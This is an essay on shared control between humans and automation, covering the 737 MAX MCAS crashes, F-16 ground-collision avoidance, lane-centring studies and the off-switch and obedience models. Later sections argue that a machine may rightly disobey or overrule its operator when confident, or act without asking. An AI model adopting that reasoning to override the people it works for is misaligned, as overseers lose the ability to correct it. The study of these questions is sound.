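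The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019) quotes KNKT's finding that the Boeing designers' assumptions about how pilots would respond followed industry guidelines but proved wrong. According to the list of contributing factors reproduced by the Aviation Safety Network, the investigators also found that the pilots had difficulty with manual handling, checklists and communication, and that similar weaknesses had appeared in training.

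The second accident is a partial test of whether information would have been enough. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board (Key.Aero). Boeing had sent information about MCAS to 737 MAX operators four months earlier, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* explains that regulators had ordered airlines to pass on instructions for dealing with unwanted trim but had not required formal training. This time the false reading began when something, most likely a bird, broke off the sensor's vane.

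Flightradar24 reports that the Ethiopian investigation named the activation of MCAS alone as the probable cause. The NTSB argued that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures then in force. France's accident bureau, BEA (2023), accepted the conclusions about MCAS but wanted more analysis of the crew's performance, especially before MCAS activated. These positions are easier to reconcile than they seem, because pilots may have enough authority to override an automated system but fail to use that authority if they must first identify the system amid several misleading alarms.

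The conflicts in both MAX accidents were mainly apparent, since the pilots also wanted to avoid a stall and a false angle reading caused MCAS to lower the nose. MCAS would not have done so with a correct reading, whereas the autopilot at Nagoya worked against the pilots even though its readings were correct. The MAX pilots were right that the aircraft needed to climb, even though they didn't know why it kept descending.

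MCAS's objective was also incomplete. Its last activation, seconds before the aircraft hit the sea, suggests that it did not take the remaining altitude into account. A better sensor would have prevented these accidents, and a limit on how often MCAS could act after a pilot had corrected it might have prevented them too.

### Taking over from a pilot who is about to crash

Letting a machine take control from the pilot can also save lives. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), fitted to F-16 fighters, predicts when an aircraft is about to hit the ground. According to Air Combat Command, the US Air Force command for combat aircraft, the system first prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls into a climb at five times the force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is on a safe path.

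Its designers ranked three requirements, which Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* sets out:

1. Do no harm. The system must not cause a loss of control or exceed the limits of the aircraft or the pilot.
2. Do not interfere. It must leave the pilot free to fly low, fight and keep close formation.
3. Prevent collisions.

The system's purpose ranks last among its priorities. When it is unclear whether there is a danger, or whether a manoeuvre would help, the system therefore does nothing, as the FAA VAIL Project explains. The paper *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft.

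Suppose, for example, that a pilot is about to crash on one low pass in 10,000, and that a system wrongly takes over on 1 per cent of the safe passes. It would interrupt the pilot about 100 times for every crash it prevented. Pilots might well switch the system off, and it would then prevent no crashes.

MCAS, by contrast, relied on one sensor and kept activating after the pilots had corrected it dozens of times. If it had ranked its objectives as Auto GCAS does and compared the two angle-of-attack readings, the 21-degree difference between them would have been a reason not to act.

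*Auto GCAS*, a page by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, lists 13 pilots and 12 F-16s saved by the system. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved since September 2014. Neither page is dated, so the counts may differ because one is older. In a case described in *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016), the pilot could not have recovered the aircraft himself.

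These numbers are plausible given the earlier record. *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) reports 34 crashes between 1992 and 2004 in which an F-16 flew into the ground while under control, with 24 deaths. That is about 2.6 crashes a year, or 21 over eight years. The FAA VAIL Project reports that the F-16 had no such accident in more than eight years after the system was introduced. Changes in training, missions and the number of aircraft flying could explain some of the decline, so the individual saves are better evidence for the system than the trend is.

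A list of saves has the opposite bias to an accident report, because it selects for success. It leaves out unnecessary interventions and pilots who would have pulled up unaided a moment later. It also comes from a task in which the pilot's and the machine's objectives rarely conflict. A pilot who is unconscious or has lost track of the ground still wants to avoid hitting it, so the machine serves the pilot's objective even while it overrides the controls. The record supports giving a machine brief, complete authority when it is very likely to be right about a shared goal, but it offers little guidance on a machine whose goal differs from the operator's.

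### Lane centring that stays on

In ordinary driving, disagreements are smaller and far more frequent. Many cars now have lane centring, which steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane. When the driver steers a little to one side, some systems stay on and steer together with the driver, while others switch off until the driver reactivates them.

The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety asked 1,260 owners of cars with partial automation how they would behave in situations that would make most drivers nervous. Ford and Nissan had designed their systems to stay on when the driver steers, while Tesla's and General Motors' systems switch off. *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that owners whose systems stayed on were 40 to 48 per cent less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. Alexandra Mueller,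 who led the study, suggests that drivers hesitate to intervene if they will then have to switch the system back on.

That explanation fits the idea that effort counts against an action. Suppose a driver wants to move 20 centimetres away from a lorry. If the system stays on, the driver only has to push lightly on the wheel. If it switches off, the driver also has to reactivate it, perhaps several times on a busy motorway. Some drivers will accept the system's position in the lane instead, and an observer who saw no opposing torque could mistake that for agreement.

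The survey can't establish this, though. Drivers were predicting their own behaviour, and people who buy a Tesla may differ from people who buy a Nissan in many other ways. Most owners in every group believed that their system shared the steering, whether it did or not. So if the design caused the difference, it probably did so through habits formed while driving rather than through owners' knowledge of the design.

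Such habits can change quickly in real driving. In IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Volvo's Pilot Assist as at the start. Once they were used to its lane centring, they were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. The simulations described earlier couldn't have produced this change. A driver with no hands on the wheel creates no measurable conflict, so a low conflict score can accompany poor supervision.

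IIHS's ratings for partial automation now include the criterion that lane centring should encourage the driver to share the steering and should not switch off automatically whenever the driver adjusts the wheel. This seems sensible for small adjustments within the lane, but less clearly right for a firm swerve, when a system that stays on might pull the driver back towards an obstacle.

These figures cover what drivers do, or expect to do, when lane centring is available, but not how many owners have turned it off permanently, or whether those owners disliked its path, its warnings or something else. The omission matters because turning the system off is the simplest way for a driver to end a lasting disagreement with it, and drivers who do so are missing from any later measurement of conflict.

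### How hard a driver may have to push

International rules keep the driver in final control of steering by limiting the force needed to override the automated system. UNECE, the UN commission that oversees vehicle regulations, sets the limit for emergency steering systems in an amendment to UN Regulation 79, which covers steering equipment. The limit is 50 newtons, roughly the force needed to hold up 5 kilograms.

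The test for systems that return a drifting car to its lane uses the same limit. In the version reproduced in Law Insider's *Overriding force test Sample Clauses*, the tester lets the car begin to leave a marked lane, waits for the system to intervene, then steers against it and records the force. The car passes if the force doesn't exceed 50 newtons. Other clauses on Law Insider allow a system to remain on standby during an override, provided the driver has priority, which permits the designs that IIHS prefers.

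These clauses may not cover some recent lane-centring systems. GlobalAutoRegs lists an amendment, in force since September 2024, that separates the scope of Regulation 79 from that of a newer rule on driver control assistance systems, which may apply instead.

The 50-newton limit allows a car to oppose its driver strongly. On a steering wheel with a radius of 19 centimetres, that force produces a torque of 9.5 newton-metres, more than eleven times the strongest torque from the motor in Griffiths and Gillespie's simulator. The threshold in the Airbus modification is higher, at 15 kilograms-force, or about 147 newtons, but a pilot who exceeds it disconnects the autopilot. A driver who overcomes the steering motor may have to keep resisting it.

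A limit on force also does not account for how long the opposition lasts or whether the driver understands it. A motor that pulls with 10 newtons towards a line the driver dislikes is well within the limit, even if it pulls for a two-hour journey. The limit also applies regardless of who is right, so a driver who wrongly believes that the road runs straight on can override the system when it is correct as easily as a driver avoiding a pothole can.

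## Designs for machines whose objectives may differ from the operator's

A machine could change how hard it pushes, work out what the operator wants, or show what it is about to do, instead of relying on a fixed force limit. It could also treat the operator's objective as unknown and wait for permission. Researchers have developed all of these designs, but few of the tests involve an operator whose objective differs from the machine's.

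### Giving way when the torques oppose

Nguyen and colleagues use their cooperativeness index, which falls when driver and motor push in opposite directions, to set the motor's authority. If the index drops below a threshold, the motor should fall back to a minimum level of assistance and leave the driver in charge. Otherwise, the motor's torque is multiplied by

Γ = 0.2 + 1 / (1 + |(η − 0.5) / 0.355|⁻⁴)

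where η measures the driver's activity from 0 to 1 and rises with both the index and the driver's own torque. Γ is close to 1 when η is 0 or 1, and falls to 0.2 when η is 0.5. An idle driver therefore gets full help and a moderately active one gets little. A driver who is working very hard gets full help again, presumably because overload is as bad for driving as inattention.

In a conflict, a low index makes η low, which would return the motor to nearly full strength just as the driver is resisting it. The controller therefore relies on the threshold to detect the conflict before this happens.

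The test used a simulated car and a computed driver. It compared the new controller with two others that always gave full assistance. One was an autonomous controller with a driver added, and the other included a model of the driver in its design, as the new controller does. The table gives the largest product, in N²m², of the two torques while they opposed each other.

| Road | Error in vehicle parameters | Autonomous controller, full assistance | Controller with driver model, full assistance | Controller with driver model, varying authority |
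|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 5% | 9.3 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Dry | 25% | 8.3 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Slippery | 5% | 23.6 | 15.5 | 14.6 |
| Slippery | 25% | 23.0 | 8.2 | 13.0 |

Most of the improvement comes from including the driver in the design. Varying the authority adds almost nothing on a dry road, and in the last row it makes the worst conflict considerably worse. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that their controller performs best on every measure, but that row contradicts this. The simulated driver and the motor were also both trying to stay in the same lane, so the simulation doesn't show what happens when their objectives differ.

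### A motor that can collaborate or compete

Nakade, Fuchs and colleagues (2023), in *Haptics based multi-level collaborative steering control for automated driving*, make the motor's response to resistance a setting, κ:

Z_A = Z₀ − κZ_H

Z_H is the software's estimate of how stiffly the driver holds the wheel to the angle they want, Z₀ is the motor's normal stiffness, and Z_A is the stiffness it actually uses. When κ is 1, the motor softens as the driver stiffens, which the paper calls collaboration. When κ is 0, the motor ignores the driver's stiffness. When κ is negative, it stiffens in response, which the paper calls competition. (In Jarrassé and colleagues' vocabulary it would still be co-activity.)

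If the driver's target wheel angle is 20 degrees, the motor's target is 0 degrees, and Z₀ is 10, the wheel settles at the average of the two targets, weighted by stiffness.

| κ | Wheel angle when the driver's stiffness is 4 | Wheel angle when the driver's stiffness is 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0° | 16.0° |
| 0 | 5.7° | 8.9° |
| −1 | 4.4° | 6.2° |
| −2 | 3.6° | 4.7° |

A driver who doubles their effort gets twice the angle when κ is 1, but gains only about one degree when κ is −2.

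On a test bench, a person steered a slalom while the motor steered toward a straight line. In collaboration, the motor resisted at first and then gradually gave way. In competition, the same slalom took more torque. In a competition test in a car at 60 kilometres per hour, with κ at −2, the driver couldn't move the car off its planned path without reaching the limit of the steering system.

The controller can also change its own target. If the driver steers the car far enough off its path for long enough, the software plans a new path that takes into account the driver's choice, such as staying in the next lane. This goes further than a human-like reference path because the driver can change the target during the drive.

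Five people made double lane changes in the test car with κ set to 0 or 1 and this replanning on or off. Drivers used less torque at κ = 1, but replanning made the larger difference. This makes mechanical sense, because with replanning off, even a motor that gives way keeps pulling towards the old lane, so the driver has to keep pushing against it. Five drivers are too few to say much about ordinary users.

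Nakade and colleagues did not include competition in the five-driver comparison. They also left the choice of κ to a higher-level controller, which they did not build. Making that choice is the hardest part, because choosing between 1 and −2 means deciding whether the driver or the machine is right. The estimate of what the driver wants is also rough. The software treats drivers as generally following the lane centre and uses their torque to infer any intended deviation, so an arm slumped on the wheel could look like a firm intention to turn.

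### Guidance that weakens with grip

A driver who wants control tends to hold the wheel more tightly. Wang, Suga and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Fixed and sEMG-Based Adaptive Shared Steering Control*, measured forearm muscle activity with an armband and used it to estimate grip. The steering guidance was at full strength when the driver's hand was relaxed and fell steadily to zero at the driver's maximum grip.

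Eighteen people made double lane changes in a simulator at 50 kilometres per hour, with and without a distracting arithmetic task. They drove unaided, with guidance fixed at a quarter of full strength, and with the adaptive guidance. When distracted, they used 1.03 newton-metres of torque unaided, 0.72 with fixed guidance and 0.64 with adaptive guidance. Their average error at the end of the first lane change was 43 centimetres unaided, 36 with fixed guidance and 32 with adaptive guidance. They preferred the adaptive version, although the differences in rated workload between the kinds of guidance were not statistically significant overall.

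The drivers hardly ever made the adaptive guidance yield. Their grip averaged about 7 per cent of maximum, which left the guidance at about 93 per cent of full strength, nearly four times as strong as the fixed version. The experiment may therefore show only that stronger guidance helps when it leads where the driver wants to go, as it did here, and not that yielding helps. A comparison with guidance fixed at 93 per cent would have distinguished the effect of strength from the effect of yielding.

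The grip figures also suggest that the design would fail a driver who disagreed with the motor's position in the lane. To reduce the guidance to the strength of the fixed version, the driver would have to squeeze the wheel at 75 per cent of their maximum grip, which few people could keep up for a whole motorway journey.

### Yielding when the goals really differ

*Impact of Shared Control Modalities on Performance and Usability of Semi-autonomous Prostheses* (Mouchoux, Bravo-Cabrera and colleagues, 2021) provides a better test of yielding. Ten able-bodied people wore a prosthetic hand on the left forearm and used it to pick up a box or a cylinder while responding to beeps. Software turned and bent the wrist as the hand approached the object. In some trials, the researchers secretly made the software aim for a wrist position 30 or 60 degrees from the one the person had chosen earlier.

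They compared three rules for sharing the hand:

- **Sequential:** any command from the user switches the automation off completely, and it returns 1.5 seconds after the last command.
- **Simultaneous:** the automation works only while the user is moving one joint, and controls the others.
- **Continuous:** the automation controls every joint except the one the user is moving.

Without the added errors, people finished faster under all three rules than when they controlled the hand themselves. The errors added a median of 3.1 seconds under the sequential rule, 6.3 under the simultaneous rule and 9.1 under the continuous rule. With the largest errors, people were slower under every rule than with manual control.

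The reason is that under the simultaneous rule, when a user corrects the wrist's rotation and then starts to bend the wrist, the software undoes the first correction. Under the sequential rule, the user can correct one joint after another without interference, as long as they don't pause too long. The result supports giving way completely over giving way joint by joint, at least when the machine's goal is badly wrong. It also shows that yielding doesn't make a bad goal harmless, since the user still needs time to notice and correct it.

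Users also changed their behaviour under the simultaneous rule, often commanding the hand to open when it was already fully open, just to get the automation to adjust the wrist. This matters for any machine that tries to infer intentions, because software that took these commands at face value would have wrongly inferred that users wanted a wider grip.

### Managing without the operator's objective

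Varga and colleagues designed their limited-information controller for cases in which the machine can measure neither the operator's target nor how far away it is. If the machine had information about what the operator wanted, it could help before a conflict began. Their example is a tractor that steers itself along a verge while an operator uses a joystick to control a long hydraulic arm. The operator cares mostly about the arm, which the tractor's steering also moves, but the machine has to keep the tractor on its own path, so their objectives differ in part.

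The software estimates the arm's error from the two parties' inputs:

x_κ = Ξ_H u_H + Ξ_A u_A

Here x_κ is the estimated error (unrelated to the steering controller's κ), and the two Ξ matrices give the error implied by each input. To find these matrices, the designers first build a controller with full information, in a simulator or test area where they can measure everything. They fit a single cost function to the way the operator and that controller behave together, and derive the matrices from it. They then tune the limited controller to steer as much like the full-information controller as possible.

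Sixteen people guided the arm along a line on a screen. Their typical error was 0.502 metres with a tractor that ignored the arm, 0.327 metres with the full-information controller and 0.349 metres with the limited one. The limited controller therefore achieved about 87 per cent of the full-information controller's improvement without measuring the arm's position. Participants rated its support 7.0 out of 10 for helpfulness, compared with 3.5 for the tractor that ignored the arm.

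Varga and colleagues also claim that the limited and full controllers perform equally well, but their test doesn't support this. The test shows that two averages are equivalent only if both of its p-values are below 0.05, and they were 0.15 and 0.43. The paper treats high values as confirmation. The difference may well be small, but data from sixteen people with widely varying errors can't establish that. The error measure also covers only the arm, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the tractor lost on its own path.

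The method can fail when the operator stops behaving like the one in the model. As a simplified example, suppose the model's operator moves the joystick 0.5 units for every metre of error in the arm's position. When the joystick moves 0.2 units, the software infers an error of 0.4 metres. A tired operator who responds half as strongly would make the same movement for an error of 0.8 metres, so the machine would give too little help when the operator needs more than usual.

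### Estimating the operator while the task runs

Online estimation is meant to catch such changes. The robot designed by Ascencio Trejo and colleagues judges how deeply the operator is reasoning from the way the system moves, so it doesn't need a sensor for the operator's input. For each candidate level j, it keeps a running total

R_j(new) = f·R_j(old) + ρ_j

where ρ_j is the latest gap between the movement predicted for that level and the actual movement, and f, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old evidence fades. The candidate's probability is proportional to e^(−βR_j), and β sets how strongly the evidence counts.

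If two candidates have errors of 0.2 and 0.5 in every interval, with f at 0.5 and β at 5, the robot gives the better candidate a probability of 0.82 after one interval, and this settles at 0.95. If the operator then changes so that the errors swap, the robot gives the two candidates equal probability after one interval and favours the other candidate by 0.82 to 0.18 after two. A smaller f would make this recovery even faster, but the robot would react more to noise.

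Suppose that both candidates fit badly, with errors of 2.2 and 2.5. The probabilities are the same, because they depend only on the difference between the totals. The robot would be 95 per cent confident in a model that predicts the operator badly, much like the software that settles on a cup when the operator wants a spoon. The robot needs the same check on how well the best candidate fits.

The check matters here because every candidate in the 2026 design has the same objective as the robot. If an operator wanted to move the arm somewhere else, the robot would still classify them as a shallow or deep reasoner and keep helping them towards the wrong place.

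### Showing what the machine intends

A machine can display its own plan instead of inferring the operator's intention. A driver who feels the wheel pull to the right with 1 newton-metre can't tell whether the controller is steering towards the lane centre, has misread a line at roadworks or has detected a cyclist on the left. A projected line showing the planned path would help the driver recognise the first two causes, and marking the cyclist would explain the third. In Chackochan and Sanguineti's study, seeing more of a partner's movements helped pairs accommodate each other, even though their preferences still differed.

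A steering wheel can also serve as a display. In Nakade and colleagues' car, the opposing torque relaxes once the software has accepted a new lane. The driver can feel this without looking away from the road at a screen. At 60 kilometres per hour, a car travels more than 8 metres during a half-second glance.

A display of the planned path is most useful in an apparent conflict. If the path runs along the old lane marking, the driver can see the mistake and steer against it with confidence. When the objectives differ, the display can't resolve the conflict. The driver who keeps twenty centimetres left learns that the motor steers towards the centre, but still prefers the left. They may even override the motor more often, because they no longer wonder whether it has detected something they missed. An experimenter who counted only disagreements would then score the display as a failure, although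 the driver was making better-informed decisions.

A clear picture of the machine's plan can persuade people even when the plan is wrong. Seeing the machine's path bend might correct a driver who wrongly believes that the road runs straight on, but it might also make a driver who is right about the road doubt themselves. A fair test would therefore include trials in which the machine is wrong, and would record whether people accepted its plan as well as how long they took.

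### Treating the operator's objective as unknown

The controllers above either have their own objective or estimate the operator's and act on the estimate. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues (2016) proposed a different arrangement, now usually called an assistance game. A person and a robot receive the same reward, so their objectives are identical by design. The reward depends on the person's preferences, which only the person knows, so the robot is uncertain about the objective.

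This gives the robot a reason to watch, ask and hold back, because it could get more reward by first learning what the person wants. It also gives the person a reason to teach. For example, someone showing the robot which cup they want might exaggerate the movement, even though a straight reach would be more efficient if the robot weren't watching. The paper proves that acting as if alone is not always the person's best strategy.

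*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) asks whether such a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. If the person always knows what is good for them, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it is better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

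Suppose an action is worth +10 to the operator with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and switching off is worth 0. The operator knows the action's actual value but sometimes makes the wrong decision.

| What the machine does | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 | 2 |
| Switches itself off | | 0 |
| Defers to an operator who never errs | 0.6 × 10 | 6 |
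| Defers to one who errs 30% of the time | 0.6 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.3 × 10 | 3 |
| Defers to one who errs 40% of the time | 0.6 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 10 | 2 |

At 40 per cent, deferring no longer has an advantage. More generally, when the stakes are equal, the machine should defer if the operator is less likely to be wrong than it is. If the machine assigns probability p, at least 0.5, to the action being good, and the operator errs with probability e, deferring is better when e is less than 1 − p.

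The rule makes deference fragile. A machine that is 99 per cent confident in its judgement will override any operator who errs more than 1 per cent of the time, and will do so wrongly if its confidence is misplaced. Uncertainty about the objective keeps the operator in charge only as long as the machine remains uncertain for good reasons.

Waiting also has a downside on a moving vehicle. If the delay from asking the operator loses 2 points, the 40 per cent limit in the example falls to 20 per cent. Switching off is also rarely worth exactly 0. A parked robot arm can safely stop, but a car in a bend still needs someone to steer, and disconnecting the autopilot at Nagoya left the stabiliser where it was.

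The machine's best choice changes again when the stakes are unequal. If a bad outcome has a value of −100 instead of −10, the expected value of acting at once is −34. The expected value of deferring to an operator who errs 30 per cent of the time is −7.8, so the machine should switch itself off without asking. Deferring is the best option only if the operator errs less than about 13 per cent of the time.

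### When obedience costs value

A driver gives a lane-keeping system many orders over time. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that infers a person's preferences from such a series of orders and then decides whether to follow each new one. The robot should always obey a person who never makes mistakes. If the person does make mistakes, a robot with a correct model can always do at least as well as an obedient one, but it has to disobey sometimes to do better.

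A driver wants to be in the centre of the lane but has unsteady hands, so half the time they steer for a line 10 centimetres to the left of centre and half the time for one 10 centimetres to the right. A machine that obeys each order is always 10 centimetres off, while one that averages the orders infers that the driver wants the centre and stays there. The second machine disobeys every order but satisfies the driver better than the driver's own steering would.

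The argument depends on the machine's model of the driver's preferences. Suppose another driver keeps 20 centimetres left of centre on streets with cars parked on the right, and stays in the centre on other streets. The model has no term for parked cars, so the machine treats the variation in the driver's orders, between 0 and 20 centimetres, as unsteadiness and settles at 10. The car is then 10 centimetres from where the driver wants it on every street, whereas an obedient machine would have positioned it correctly.

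Judged by their orders alone, the two drivers differ only by a shift to the left. Milli and colleagues find that a disobedient robot can do worse than one that always obeys if its model leaves out something the person cares about, and they study ways for a robot to detect that its model is wrong. They favour a robot that may disobey but errs on the side of obedience. That seems right for steering, where a driver has many reasons for choosing a line and an engineer will have thought of only some of them. The results concern mathematical models of people, though, and real drivers might also change their orders once they noticed that the car was ignoring some of them.

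### Yielding to someone who is wrong

One objection to these designs is that a machine that yields gives no protection when the operator is wrong. A driver who grips the wheel firmly while drifting towards a ditch would switch off the grip-based guidance. The motor set to collaborate would soften, and a machine that defers would ask permission from a driver who wrongly believes the road continues straight. Provan and Sohége's sleeping driver did best under machine-dominant blending, which yields very little.

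Still, the objection doesn't justify a machine that always resists. The rule from the off-switch example suggests when it should, provided that e is the operator's error rate in that particular situation. An unconscious driver's failure to object is no evidence of whether the machine should act, so e is 50 per cent and the machine should act whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. An alert driver who chooses a position in the lane may be wrong about their own preference only 5 per cent of the time. The machine would need to be more than 95 per cent sure to overrule that driver, and it is unlikely to be that sure about someone else's taste.

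Designers can therefore let the machine yield in ordinary driving and reserve overrides for a few dangers that nearly every driver wants to avoid, as the F-16's ground-collision system does. Nakade and colleagues suggest a similar override for cars, a strong but brief counter-torque to prevent a collision. In their terms, κ would stay at 1 on a normal road and turn negative only when a crash was imminent. They haven't tested this switch, and it could be unpleasant because a wheel that had been yielding to the driver would suddenly push back.

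That is a reason to make overrides predictable. Drivers should know which situations trigger one, what the wheel will do and when they will get control back. They also need some protection from mistaken overrides. A driver may steer towards a hedge to avoid a child who has run into the road, and software that has detected the hedge but not the child will predict an avoidable crash. The driver still has a chance to correct the software if it turns the wheel once and then yields when the driver steers back, but must counter it repeatedly if it starts again every few seconds, as MCAS did.
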